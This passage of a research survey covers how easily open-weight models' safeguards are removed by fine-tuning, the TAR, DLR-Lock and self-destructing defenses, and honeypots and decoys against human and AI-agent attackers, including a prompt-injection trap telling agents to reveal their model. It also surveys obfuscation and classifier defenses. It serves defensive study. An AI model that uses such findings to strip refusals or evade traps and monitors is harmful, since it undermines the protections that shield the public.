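| RMU | Not reached in 510 steps | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 steps | 40 steps | 33 steps |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 steps | 126 steps | 66 steps |

A researcher who tried only the smallest step size would have concluded that all three defenses withstood more than 500 steps. At the other two settings shown, TAR withstood four to seven times as many steps as the undefended model, but it lasted at most 126 steps, which is still a short training run. A model whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of its pre-training data lasted 126 steps at the largest step size, about twice as long as TAR, though it was built on a different base model.

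Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tried to make such comparisons fairer by searching for good settings separately for each attack on each model. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defenses, and allowed 40 trials for each combination. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to those that complied and were specific and convincing. To exclude models that the attack had broken, they kept only results where the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%.

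For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended. However, the TAR model answered only about 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly before any attack, against about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the gap came from answers that did not follow the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as those with 8 billion.

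Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and tuned two of them against a weakened attack that was short and used only 2% harmful examples. Tuning cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in one case but helped less in others. Against the full attack, every version still scored at least 0.82. The weakened attack resembles an accident more than an adversary's effort, so these results fit the distinction Rosati and colleagues draw. However, the benchmark covers only refusal and provides little evidence about models that never learned the hazardous material. It also measures how harmful a model can become more directly than how much an attacker must spend to get there.

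Attackers can also train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defenses to four models and continued the same attack well past the short runs common in earlier tests. Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. On one model, trained with the largest step size, the six defended versions finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version. In one clear exception, a defended model never scored above 0.069, but it had started with much lower general ability than its undefended counterpart. Each run used a single random seed, and an even longer attack might have broken that model's defense too.

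### Model locking

Some later defenses try to raise the price of each training step as well as the number of steps. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define model locking in terms of the attacker's total bill. Let *C*(*f* → *p*) be the cost, in hours of graphics-processor time, of the cheapest way to bring the original model *f* to performance *p* on a new task, including any search for good settings. A locked model *g* must satisfy

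*C*(*g* → *p*) ≥ κ × *C*(*f* → *p*)

for some locking factor κ greater than 1, while remaining about as capable as the original. The definition assumes that the attacker knows the method, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

They argue that simple rescalings of the weights fail because an informed attacker can detect and reverse them. Using training to find weights that resist further training is difficult because the defender has to solve the kind of optimization problem that the defense is meant to make hard. In a small experiment, they tried 29 penalty strengths at three step sizes, and none produced weights that both behaved like the original and scored high on their measures of resistance, even though such weights exist.

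Their own method, DLR-Lock, replaces certain blocks of the model with stacks of about 140 to 150 thin layers that compute nearly the same thing with a similar number of weights. The extra layers add little memory when someone runs the model, because the program can discard each intermediate result once the next layer has used it. They add much more during training, because a training program normally has to keep those results so it can work backward through the layers and find out how each weight affected the outcome.

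Sakamoto and colleagues tested the lock by fine-tuning a model with 600 million parameters on ordinary encyclopedia text. The locked model needed 4.8 times as much text to reach its best result as the unlocked model needed to match it. The locked model also had to recompute intermediate results to save memory, which added a third to the computation, for a total of 4.8 × 4/3, or 6.4, times as much computation as the unlocked model. The measured time ratio was 109, but that figure includes the effect of slow software that an attacker could improve. The lock lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 40.3% to 36.8%, and it also increases the computation needed for harmless fine-tuning.

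The limit theorem does not cover the additional memory and computation per step, because these come from the model's structure, not its curvature. It may be relevant to the factor of 4.8, which reflects slower learning. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that an attacker can also get around the lock by recovering an unlocked copy with roughly the resources the developer used for locking, although doing so efficiently requires data similar to the developer's. If recovery took as much work as 1,000 ordinary fine-tuning runs and 10,000 people used the copy, it would add a tenth of a run for each of them.

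Neither SpecDef nor DLR-Lock protects refusal from attacks that involve no training. Both leave the model's behavior nearly unchanged, so an attacker may still be able to suppress refusal by intervening in the activations. They are therefore better suited to protecting a model that lacks hazardous knowledge, because adding that knowledge to the weights requires training.

### Self-destructing models

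A self-destructing model loses its general abilities when someone trains it toward harmful behavior. Zloczower and colleagues describe three recent versions. CTRAP trains the model so that, after a simulated step of harmful training, it answers ordinary conversation with a fixed error word. SEAM arranges the weights so that improvement on harmful tasks makes the model worse at harmless ones. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, in the hope that undoing this training will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

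Whether the limit theorem applies depends on what causes the collapse. It covers SpecDef, which breaks a model by making the training steps unstable. It does not directly cover a defense that lets harmful training proceed at normal speed but makes the model lose ability as a result. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a durable self-destructing model, but that is not evidence that one exists.

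The experiments give little reason to expect current methods to make a model useless to an attacker who removes its safeguards. Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP and SDD, but not SEAM. In the run where they describe CTRAP's effect on ability as most noticeable, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while accuracy on general tests fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. An attacker would probably accept that loss. Accuracy fell further, from 45.5% to 25.5%, on one model protected by VAA, a defense designed to preserve refusal rather than destroy ability, but harmfulness still reached 0.363 during the attack. The attack in these runs used only harmful examples and did not try to repair the damage, so an adaptive attacker might keep more of the model's abilities.

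## Experiments where the defender keeps control: networks and hosted models

Most of the experimental evidence for deception as a defense comes from systems that the defender still controlled during the attack. Some researchers have measured how decoys in computer networks affect human intruders and, more recently, AI agents. Others have used decoys to protect language models that customers can reach only over the internet. The more an experiment relied on monitoring, later changes or secrecy, the less its results apply to open-weight models, because developers give up all three at release.

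### Human intruders

The Tularosa study tested decoys on professional red teamers, who are hired to attack networks and report their weaknesses. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the results of 123 of the 139 participants. Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but ignored everything else, so every attack on them failed. Some participants read a warning that there might be deception on the network. The researchers assigned decoys and warnings independently, so one group received the warning but had no decoys.

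| Measure | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported (average) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for one well-known exploit against real machines (average) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Participants who faced decoys made less progress. When their commands included a machine's address, it was a decoy's about half the time. The difference in copied files narrowly missed statistical significance. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues left out some non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so the published effects may look more consistent than the full set of results.

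The decoys were also good alarms. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

Warned participants touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for those who had no warning, and set off more alerts in total. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the warning slowed people down. The warning could also have helped some of them avoid decoys, although the researchers saw no evidence of that. The group with both decoys and a warning set off the fewest alerts for attacks on real machines, a measure that is easier to interpret. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, though some people in that group blamed their failures on deception that was not there.

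Decoys also changed what participants believed about the network. Among those who faced decoys without a warning, equal numbers called the network secure and insecure. In every other group, those who called it insecure outnumbered those who called it secure by more than two to one. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, writing that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot".

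The participants had only one day, while more than half said their usual engagements last a week or longer, and they risked nothing if detected. A smaller body of evidence on a different technique gives similar results. In the Moonraker study, which Ferguson-Walter and colleagues summarize, the defenders intercepted certain commands on a machine and returned prepared output. Fewer participants completed the task than in a group without deception, and those who did took longer.

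Of the effects in the Tularosa study, only the alarms needed monitoring, so decoys could still waste attackers' effort and create doubt after a model is released. However, the study's participants could learn about a machine only by sending it traffic, whereas anyone who downloads a model can inspect it directly.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has tried deception in working organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that the program involved 121 organizations and 14 suppliers. Most participants thought deception could be valuable, particularly for detecting new kinds of threat, but ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* notes a lack of outcome-based measures. The trials are therefore better evidence of whether organizations can use these products than of how many attacks the products stop.

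The Centre also found that decoys need constant adjustment. Badly configured ones may miss attacks, give defenders false confidence or even let intruders in. An organization can correct such mistakes as its network changes, but a model developer cannot correct decoys in an open-weight model after release. Despite these risks, the American cybersecurity agency also recommends decoys, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers*.

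### Decoys that respond to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Agents can now conduct much of a network attack without human help, and researchers have begun to design decoys for them. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky used false leads, planted credentials and loops to exploit agents' weaknesses, such as limited memory, and reported protecting all eleven of their test machines.

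In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the decoy while the attack was under way. Their system generates new false files and services based on the attacking agent's latest probe, the interaction history and what the decoy has already shown. It checks that each addition is consistent with the rest before the agent sees it. They tested four attacking models on 15 web applications with known vulnerabilities. No agent verifiably exploited the real application in any of the 60 combinations, even with three attempts.

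This result relied on the defender monitoring and making later changes at every step. A downloaded model retains a little of that ability to change, because it composes a new answer to each request and can adapt a falsehood to the conversation. But it keeps no record of earlier conversations unless the user supplies one. A user who suspects an answer can start again, ask the same question and look for contradictions. Wang and colleagues could prevent this because they kept the history themselves.

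### Whether agents recognize a decoy

The agents in those experiments had no instructions for recognizing deception. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) tested what happens when an attacker supplies such instructions. They ran three language models against eleven arrangements of real services and honeypots, twelve times each. One version of the agent received only the raw results of its probes. The other also received a list of known honeypot signs to look for in those results and a rule for classifying honeypots. Both versions used the same models, probes and targets.

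Each version of the agent encountered 1,008 honeypots. The agent without the clues identified 19% of them, and the agent with the clues identified 97%. The telltale signs appeared about equally often in both sets of results, so the agent without the clues mostly had the evidence but failed to interpret it as deception. This agent did much better with an imitation of a remote login service, where it identified 98 of 144 (68%), than with imitations of industrial equipment, where it identified 11%. The agent with the clues wrongly called the real login service a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. The test included no real industrial equipment, so the false-alarm rate there is unknown.

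The 97% applies to widely used, open-source honeypots whose flaws other researchers had already published. It shows that agents can apply a supplied rule, which is easier than discovering an unfamiliar decoy. A honeypot's operator can fix the flaw, an option that the developer of an open-weight model lacks once the weights are released. Many operators are slow to do so, however. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey of 7,605 honeypots on the internet in which 27% had not been updated for more than two and a half years.

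An agent may recognize a trap and still attack it. Prinos, Brush and Denton, researchers at the security company Horizon3, gave 21 models a questionnaire originally designed for human attackers. It contained 174 examples of material such as file listings and web traffic, and the models marked which lines they would attack and which looked like traps. According to the company's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the models chose to attack planted traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human participants in an earlier study. When a model mentioned a trap in its written reasoning, it still chose to attack one 73% of the time.

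The company interprets this as a gap between recognition and action, but some of the gap may come from traps that the models missed. In one of its examples, a model correctly identified two lines as traps, then attacked a third trap, which it described as a real target. Mistakes on a questionnaire also have few consequences. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered in a single turn with no tools or memory, so the test did not cover how an agent behaves over a long attack. Horizon3 also has a commercial interest, since it sells security software and describes itself in *Beyond the Perimeter* as a partner in the British program.

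Tests with live agents offer some support. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set an obvious trap on a server by adding text that told any visiting agent to reveal which model it was running. In the 21 runs they examined for suspicion, every agent recognized the text as an attempt to manipulate it, and 12 also called the whole server a trap. They kept attacking but told their operators. A person supervising an agent could read such a report and abandon the target, so the agent's willingness to enter a trap offers limited protection in that case.

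### Alarm, diversion and delay

Horizon3 found that decoys did not significantly distract AI agents from real weaknesses. The agents tended to choose both the decoy and the real weakness, whereas deception had cut the targeting of real risks by 22% in the earlier human study. Horizon3 therefore advises defenders to use decoys mainly to detect AI attackers and not to expect them to protect the real target. If that is right, open-weight developers lose the main benefit of decoys when they release a model, because they can no longer detect attackers.

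Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) presents evidence that decoys can do more. Tracebit sells deception products and also ran the test itself. The company gave seven models limited access to a realistic cloud account and two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data. The account already contained ordinary tripwires. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs with only these tripwires, but in only 13 of 70 when Tracebit added nine kinds of trap at once.

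One of the most effective traps was a false security report that labeled real targets as decoys. Four of the models had reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs, but in only 2 of 40 when the report was the only trap. Some agents believed the report and stopped early. This differs from Horizon3's result, perhaps because an agent in a live system must choose where to spend its time, while a model answering a questionnaire can mark every promising line.

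The traps stopped the strongest attackers less often. OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all nine traps, although its average run time rose from 9 minutes to 81 and the average cost of using the model rose from $5.55 to $21.77. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. Tracebit excluded runs that ended in refusals, blocks by the model's provider or technical failures, so the results cover only agents that were willing and able to attack.

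The false report relied on the defender controlling the contents and keeping secret which targets were real. A developer controls a model's contents until publication and could, for instance, plant misleading signals about which parts of the model produce refusal. But the agents in Tracebit's test mostly believed the report without checking it, whereas someone with a downloaded model can test such a signal on a private copy.

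The traps that caused delay differ in how much they depend on the defender. One was a slow recovery service that kept the agent waiting and retrying, so the defender had to keep a server running. Another used encrypted material that took substantial computation to open. With that trap alone, one model took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective, up from 4, but it succeeded in all ten runs. This kind of puzzle could still impose work after someone copies it, so it is closer to the defenses that try to make fine-tuning expensive. It also shares their weakness, since an attacker who finishes the work can share the result.

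Tracebit's earlier traps used short pieces of text to trigger the attacking model's safeguards and make it refuse to continue. The company reports that these traps cut complete takeovers of the account from 36% to 1%. The method depends on safeguards controlled by the attacking model's developer, so it would probably do little against an attacker who has removed the refusals from an open-weight model.

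### Warnings, clues and new traps

Results from the human and AI experiments seem to conflict on whether a defender should admit to using decoys. In the Tularosa study, participants who faced decoys and had been warned about them did worst. hrbrmstr reports that Tracebit repeated the comparison with AI agents and found that merely telling them decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. But in the experiment by Cordeiro and colleagues, information about decoys helped the attacker a great deal.

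The difference probably arose because a list of telltale signs lets an intruder tell real machines from decoys, while a vague warning only gives the intruder a reason to distrust every machine. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues likewise wrote that revealing details such as the product in use or the location of the decoys would probably make the decoys less effective. In the British trials, about 90% of organizations preferred not to reveal that they used deception at all.

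A network operator can announce that there are decoys but keep the details private. An open-weight model's file contains the details of any decoys, so attackers who study it can get information closer to the clues in Cordeiro's experiment than to the single sentence in the Tularosa study.

Defenders who run their own systems can also replace a decoy after attackers learn about it. Pasquini and colleagues describe deception as a "depreciating asset" and built an automated process to produce more of it. One AI model designs a trap, others attack it, and the designer revises it based on the results and interviews with the attacking agents.

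Their traps are meant to identify which model is behind an attack. For example, a false service asks a visiting model to name itself as an ordinary step in connecting, then asks for short pieces of writing whose style may reveal which model it is. Together, the stated name and the writing style identified the right model out of 15 in about 90% of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the stated names were right in only 8% of runs, down from 95%, but writing style alone still identified the model in 77%. The method relies entirely on monitoring, and keeping it up to date requires the defender to keep making changes. A developer could use the same updating process to improve decoys, but only before publishing the model.

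### Decoy models behind a hosted service

A company that hosts a language model can choose how to answer each request. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) uses this control to send suspected attackers to a decoy model. A small classifier scores each request for several kinds of misuse. Requests with low scores go to the real model and the others go to the decoy, which answers while the operator records the conversation and uses it to improve the classifier. The classifier also tracks each session, so it can catch someone who spreads an attack over several mild-looking messages.

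The classifier added a median delay of 38 milliseconds and caught 91.8% of malicious requests in a test of 103 requests. In a larger test it caught 98%, but 18% of the requests it flagged were harmless. It was especially prone to flagging harmless technical questions in Chinese. An early version also diverted 30% of legitimate security research, which further training reduced to 3.3%. Legitimate users rarely touch a network honeypot, but here the defender has to guess which requests are malicious, and legitimate users are sent to the decoy when their requests are wrongly flagged.

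Jin tested several decoys for how closely they resembled the real model:

| Decoy | Agreement with the real model on harmless requests |
|---|---|
| A separate model from the same family | 92.9% |
| Prepared replies, with a false credential added to every one | 7.6% |
| Prepared replies, with bait added only to suspicious requests and worded naturally | 88.9% |

A decoy is easy to recognize when its bait appears everywhere, and much less so when the bait appears selectively. These figures compare answers to harmless requests, whereas an attacker would be judging answers to harmful ones, so they do not establish that an attacker would be fooled.

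Jin assumes that attackers can send requests but cannot see how the classifier scores them internally. In one test, an attacker who could see only the final score rewrote 40 detected requests over four rounds, and only one escaped detection. A developer who releases a model for download loses the control behind this result, and users can leave out the classifier as they can any separate filter. If the developer published both the real model and the decoy, users would run the real one. Jin also mentions HoneyTrap, a related defense in which several AI agents deceive people who try to get past a model's safeguards through conversation. For a defense to survive release, the choice between a real and a false answer has to happen within a single set of weights. The later experiments that use honeypots as training data take this approach.

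### Useless knowledge for people copying a model

Someone who cannot download a hosted model can still try to copy it by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to make the copier use those questions on knowledge that is true but of little use. In medicine, for example, their decoy material includes the obsolete theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids.

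They treat copying as a game with a fixed budget of *B* questions. The copier's advantage is the improvement in the copied model:

Advantage = Utility(copy after *B* questions) − Utility(copy before any questions)

The defender cannot block or slow the questions, but can influence what they are about. Dai and Dong prepared 1,500 topics each for medicine and finance, keeping only those that barely improved a test model trained on them, and linked each topic to three others in the same set. When a session looks like an attempt to copy the model, the service adds a phrase mentioning one of these topics to its normal answer. A program that chooses its next question from names in earlier answers will probably ask about that topic, and each new answer offers three more.

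The service starts adding leads when a question's suspicion score passes 0.6. Every question starts at 0.20. A long question adds 0.15, words typical of copying, such as "define", can add up to another 0.15, and a further amount grows with the number of questions in the session. If a copier has a budget of 1,000 questions and every question earns both additions in full, the score after *n* questions is 0.50 plus 0.7 × *n*/1,000, up to a maximum of 0.85. It therefore passes 0.6 at the 143rd question. A copier can delay this by dividing the same questions among several sessions, because the service counts each session separately.

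The defense reduced agreement between the copy and the original by an average of 6.2% across medicine, finance and law. The effect is modest, but Dai and Dong found no loss of accuracy for legitimate users. Because the added material is true, a user the service wrongly suspects receives an irrelevant remark but no false information. The defense works best against copiers who use each answer to choose the next question, and less well against those who prepare their questions in advance.

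The defense relied on monitoring to find suspicious sessions, on keeping secret which topics were useless, and on a limit to how many questions the copier could ask. Someone who downloads an open-weight model already has the copy and can ask it questions, paying only to run it. True but useless answers could still waste that person's time, but without a limit on questions they would no longer displace useful ones.

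## Precedents where the attacker holds the protected object: software and classifiers

Copy-protected software is the closest older case to an open-weight model. Anyone who runs a program on their own computer can study it for as long as they like, change it and share the changed copy. If the program works offline, its publisher can't see this or alter the copy afterwards. Classifiers, which sort images or files into categories, are a looser match. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers often assume that the attacker has a copy of the model or knows a lot about it, but the attacker's goal is to fool a copy that someone else runs.

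### Obfuscated programs

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works as before but is harder to understand. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, tested two kinds. Identifier renaming destroys information by replacing informative names, such as "fuelLevel", with random ones. Opaque predicates add conditions whose result the defender knows but a reader can't easily work out. One result leads to the real code and the other to a kind of decoy, a faulty imitation that never runs.

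In five experiments, 74 students tried to understand and alter a car-racing game and a chat program. The alterations resembled real cheating, such as giving a car unlimited fuel. Three of the experiments compared protected code with plain code:

| Participants | Protection | Successful changes, plain code | Successful changes, protected code | Average minutes per success, plain and protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
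| 10 master's students | Renaming | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 and 14.8 |
| 22 doctoral students | Renaming | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 and 9.9 |
| 16 master's students | Decoy branches | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 and 8.6 |

Renaming made students fail more often, while the decoy branches only slowed them down. In two further experiments that compared the methods directly, undergraduates took an average of 32.9 minutes to answer a question about the code correctly with renaming and 17.9 with decoy branches, but master's students showed no significant difference. Ceccato and colleagues tested only decoy branches that standard tools could translate back into readable code, so stronger versions might do better. Still, the results favor removing information over surrounding it with false leads. The evidence on open-weight models also favors removal, since filtering harmful material out of the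 training data protects them better than defenses added later.

Averages can overstate the protection because the fastest attacker may share their work, a problem that Ceccato and colleagues call "break once run everywhere". Among the doctoral students, the fastest time was longer with renaming on only four of the eight tasks. On one of those four, that time rose from one minute to ten.

Data obfuscation disguises the values that a program works with. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Viticchié, Regano and colleagues, 2017) studied a method that packs several variables into one. For example, the values 3 and 5 become 5 × 2³² + 3, or 21,474,836,483, and the program extracts each value when it needs it. Fifteen students, one of whom the researchers later excluded, attacked two lottery programs. With obfuscation, the average time spent rose from 6.5 to 56 minutes on the easier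 program and from 30 to 95 minutes on the harder one. These averages include failed attempts, and each session lasted only about 105 minutes, so the true delay on the harder program may have been longer.

Successes per unit of time fell about sixfold. The share of students who succeeded also fell, from 9 of 13 to 6 of 14, but the sample was too small for that difference to be statistically significant. Students facing the disguised code spent more of their time running it and observing its behavior. Someone who downloads a model can likewise run it and observe its activations.

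Another form of protection translates a program into instructions for an invented processor. *ShieldedCode* (2026) describes a way to disguise the program differently each time, a form of software diversity. Automated pattern matching recovered nothing from its output, compared with 43% to 61% of the patterns in programs protected by older products. People can still share a program once they have broken it, as they can with distinct copies of a model. Automation can also shorten the delays that researchers measured with students. The tool in *ReSMT* (2025) reconstructed all five obfuscated test programs, most of which were difficult to analyze by hand.

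### Delayed and disguised failure

The developer Insomniac tried to make crackers, people who remove a program's copy protection, believe they had succeeded when they had not in *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, a PlayStation game from 2000. Crackers had broken the previous Spyro game in little over a week. *Keeping the Pirates at Bay* (Dodd, 2001) explains what Insomniac added for the sequel.

Ordinary copy protection checks that the disc is an original, and a cracker defeats it by removing the check. Insomniac therefore added "crack protection", code that detects changes to the game itself using checksums, which are numbers calculated from a block of data. A simple checksum is the total of the numbers in the block. For 3, 5, 2 and 4 the total is 14, but a cracker who changes the 5 to 6 can keep it at 14 by changing the 2 to 1. A second checksum that adds only the first and third numbers would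 expose the change, because it would fall from 5 to 4. Insomniac used more complex checksums on overlapping parts of the data and scattered copies of the checking code throughout the game.

When the game detected a change, it removed eggs and gems that the player needed to reach later levels, usually in a level other than the one on screen. It did not stop, because that would have told the cracker where to look. It also crashed in odd ways, and the European version switched languages at random. Dodd assumed that crackers rarely played far into a game before releasing their work. Several faulty cracks circulated, and users could not tell whether the crack was bad, they had applied it wrongly or the disc had copied badly. Some users who had not yet seen a faulty crack fail insisted that it worked.

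*Operation Flashpoint* used a similar delay. According to GamesRadar's *Gaming's most fiendish anti-piracy tricks*, its makers put deliberate errors on the original disc, which copying software corrected. If the errors were missing, the game still ran, but it gradually made the player's guns less accurate and the enemies harder to kill.

A working crack for *Year of the Dragon* took more than two months to appear, and the European version took another month to crack. Dodd says that most games make 30% to 50% of their sales in the first two months, so the delay covered the most valuable period. But the comparison involves only two games, and he acknowledges that the effect on piracy is extremely hard to measure. Two months was a good result for the time, when crackers could break standard copy protection in less than a day. The longest delay in these accounts was for *Dungeon Master*, which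 went uncracked for almost a year on one home computer, according to the Slovenian magazine Računalniške novice.

The protection took one programmer three to four weeks to build, and all the work on it came to slightly less than 2% of the programming budget. It also made testing harder, because its effects looked like ordinary bugs. Insomniac worried most that the protection would sabotage legitimate copies, so the team kept a switch that could remove it before release. A model developer who adds disguised failure has the same reason to worry. Even when the protection works as intended, it can hurt people who had no part in the cracking. In Well-Played, a player recalled struggling with the sabotaged game, sometimes in tears, before a character revealed that the copy was pirated.

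The crackers eventually bypassed the checks without removing them all. Dodd was not sure how, but he suspected that they got past the copy protection when the game started and then restored the original data in memory, so that later checks found nothing wrong. The checks ran on the crackers' machines, where the crackers could control what the checks examined.

### Trapdoors in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to fool a classifier. Attackers usually make one by running a program that searches for small changes that push the classifier toward the wrong answer. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) planted false weaknesses, called trapdoors, in a classifier for that search to find.

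Suppose a defender wants to stop attackers from making a classifier mistake other road signs for speed-limit signs. The defender trains the classifier to label any image containing a certain pattern as a speed-limit sign. This creates a shortcut to the wrong answer that is easier to find than the classifier's natural weaknesses. The defender also records the activations that the pattern produces. An attacker's search tends to find this shortcut and produce an image with similar activations, which a separate detector can flag.

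Shan and colleagues reported high detection rates against several standard attacks and almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. They assumed the attacker could read the classifier's weights but did not have the training data or the detector. If an attacker learned about the trapdoor and the detector, the operator could replace them. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, partly broke the defense in 2020, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed around the trapdoors weakened it.

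They argue that if an attacker retrains his copy to remove the trapdoors, adversarial examples he develops on it will generally fail against the original, which the operator is still using. The defense therefore depends heavily on someone other than the attacker running the classifier. In safety removal, the attacker wants to use the model himself, so the cleaned copy is all he needs.

### Pools of classifiers

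A moving target defense can switch among several classifiers so that an attacker doesn't know which one will receive their image. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) chooses the switching probabilities with a Stackelberg game, in which the operator commits to the probabilities first and the attacker responds. The paper assumes the attacker learns the probabilities and picks the attack that works best against them.

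The table shows how well this worked on three networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each figure in the first three rows is the percentage of altered images that a network still classified correctly. The last two rows are calculated from those figures.

| Network in use | Attack designed for A | Attack designed for B | Attack designed for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| B | 36.4 | 2.0 | 38.1 |
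| C | 35.7 | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Each equally often | 27.9 | 24.5 | 40.8 |
| A 27.4%, B 6.1%, C 66.5% of the time | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

An operator who always uses network A gets 11.6% accuracy in the worst case. Using all three networks equally often raises the worst case to 24.5%, which occurs when the attacker designs the attack for B. The game's solution uses B less often and makes all three attacks equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. On ordinary digits, this mixture would be about 98.8% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the best single network.

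The classifier still got about 70% of the altered digits wrong. With six networks and a large set of photographs, accuracy under attack was 42%, compared with 6% to 22% for the single networks. The mixture used there would lower accuracy on ordinary photographs to about 92%, from 95.5% for the best network. Sengupta and colleagues say the main limit is that an attack on one network tends to work on others. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this kind of system a weak moving target, because an attacker who knows a small pool may find one image that fools every network in it.

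*Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a defense that assembles a new random group of networks for every request. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes a system that instead keeps a pool of ten models and replaces the whole pool after 1,000 queries. Each model is a variant of a base classifier, made by adding random noise to its weights and retraining it on differently altered images. Some variants are also trained on correctly labeled adversarial examples. Unlike the first version of Morphence, this one has a detector that sends suspicious images to the adversarially trained variants and other images to the rest.

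The following figures are percentages of small color photographs classified correctly. The gradient attack uses full access to the base classifier, while the query attack uses only the system's answers to images the attacker submits.

| Defense | Ordinary images | Gradient attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 10.1 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial training of one classifier | 75.4 | 14.5 | 59.1 |
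| First version of Morphence | 82.7 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| Second version, less sensitive detector | 83.3 | 28.2 | 70.1 |
| Second version, more sensitive detector | 79.4 | 52.0 | 75.1 |

Most of the gain against the gradient attack came from the detector, and making the detector more sensitive lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about four percentage points. To measure what renewing the pool added, Amich and colleagues took images from the query attack that had fooled one pool and tested them on later pools. About 87% of the altered digits failed, but only 21% of the altered photographs did, so the new photograph models shared most of the old models' weaknesses despite having new weights.

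### The malware-detector evaluation

Researchers who design a defense may not find the attacks that defeat it. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested four moving target defenses as malware detectors, including MTDeep and the first version of Morphence. The attacker tried to get malware classified as harmless. In the setting that was harder for the attacker, they saw only the detector's verdicts and did not know that it was a moving target.

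In some attacks, the attacker trained substitute models on those verdicts. Across several versions of these attacks, the moving targets missed an average of 56% and 50% of the altered samples on two sets of Android software, and 13% on a set of Windows software, where the attacker could make fewer kinds of change. Attacks that repeatedly altered a sample and queried the detector succeeded more often, with average success rates of 69% to 90% across all the defenses tested, some of which were not moving targets. These attacks usually needed fewer than 150 queries.

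The defenses often moved too little. MTDeep's game produced a strategy that always chose the same model, so the defense never moved. Morphence changed only after a fixed number of queries, which the attacker could estimate by submitting one sample thousands of times and noting when the verdict changed. The attacker could then finish an attack before the next change. Samples that had evaded MTDeep or Morphence kept evading it in, on average, all 100 repeat attempts. StratDef, which chooses among more varied models, held up better against attacks using substitute models, but attackers with access to the training data could still often evade it through queries.

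These tests altered lists of software features and did not produce working malware. MTDeep and Morphence were originally image defenses, so the results don't give their failure rates on images. They do show that a moving target that looks unpredictable in its design can behave almost like a fixed one in use. Rashid and Such recommend more varied models, changes that users cannot trigger and monitoring for suspicious queries. A developer could vary the models before publishing weights, but the other two recommendations require control of the running system.

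### Duration, disclosure and reuse

The reported delays in software ranged from a few minutes in the student experiments to almost a year for *Dungeon Master*. *Year of the Dragon* took a little over two months to crack, and that delay was valuable to Insomniac because game sales fall off quickly. A similar delay would help the developer of an open-weight model if much of the potential harm came soon after release, or if others used the time to prepare. Otherwise, the delay would mostly postpone the harm.

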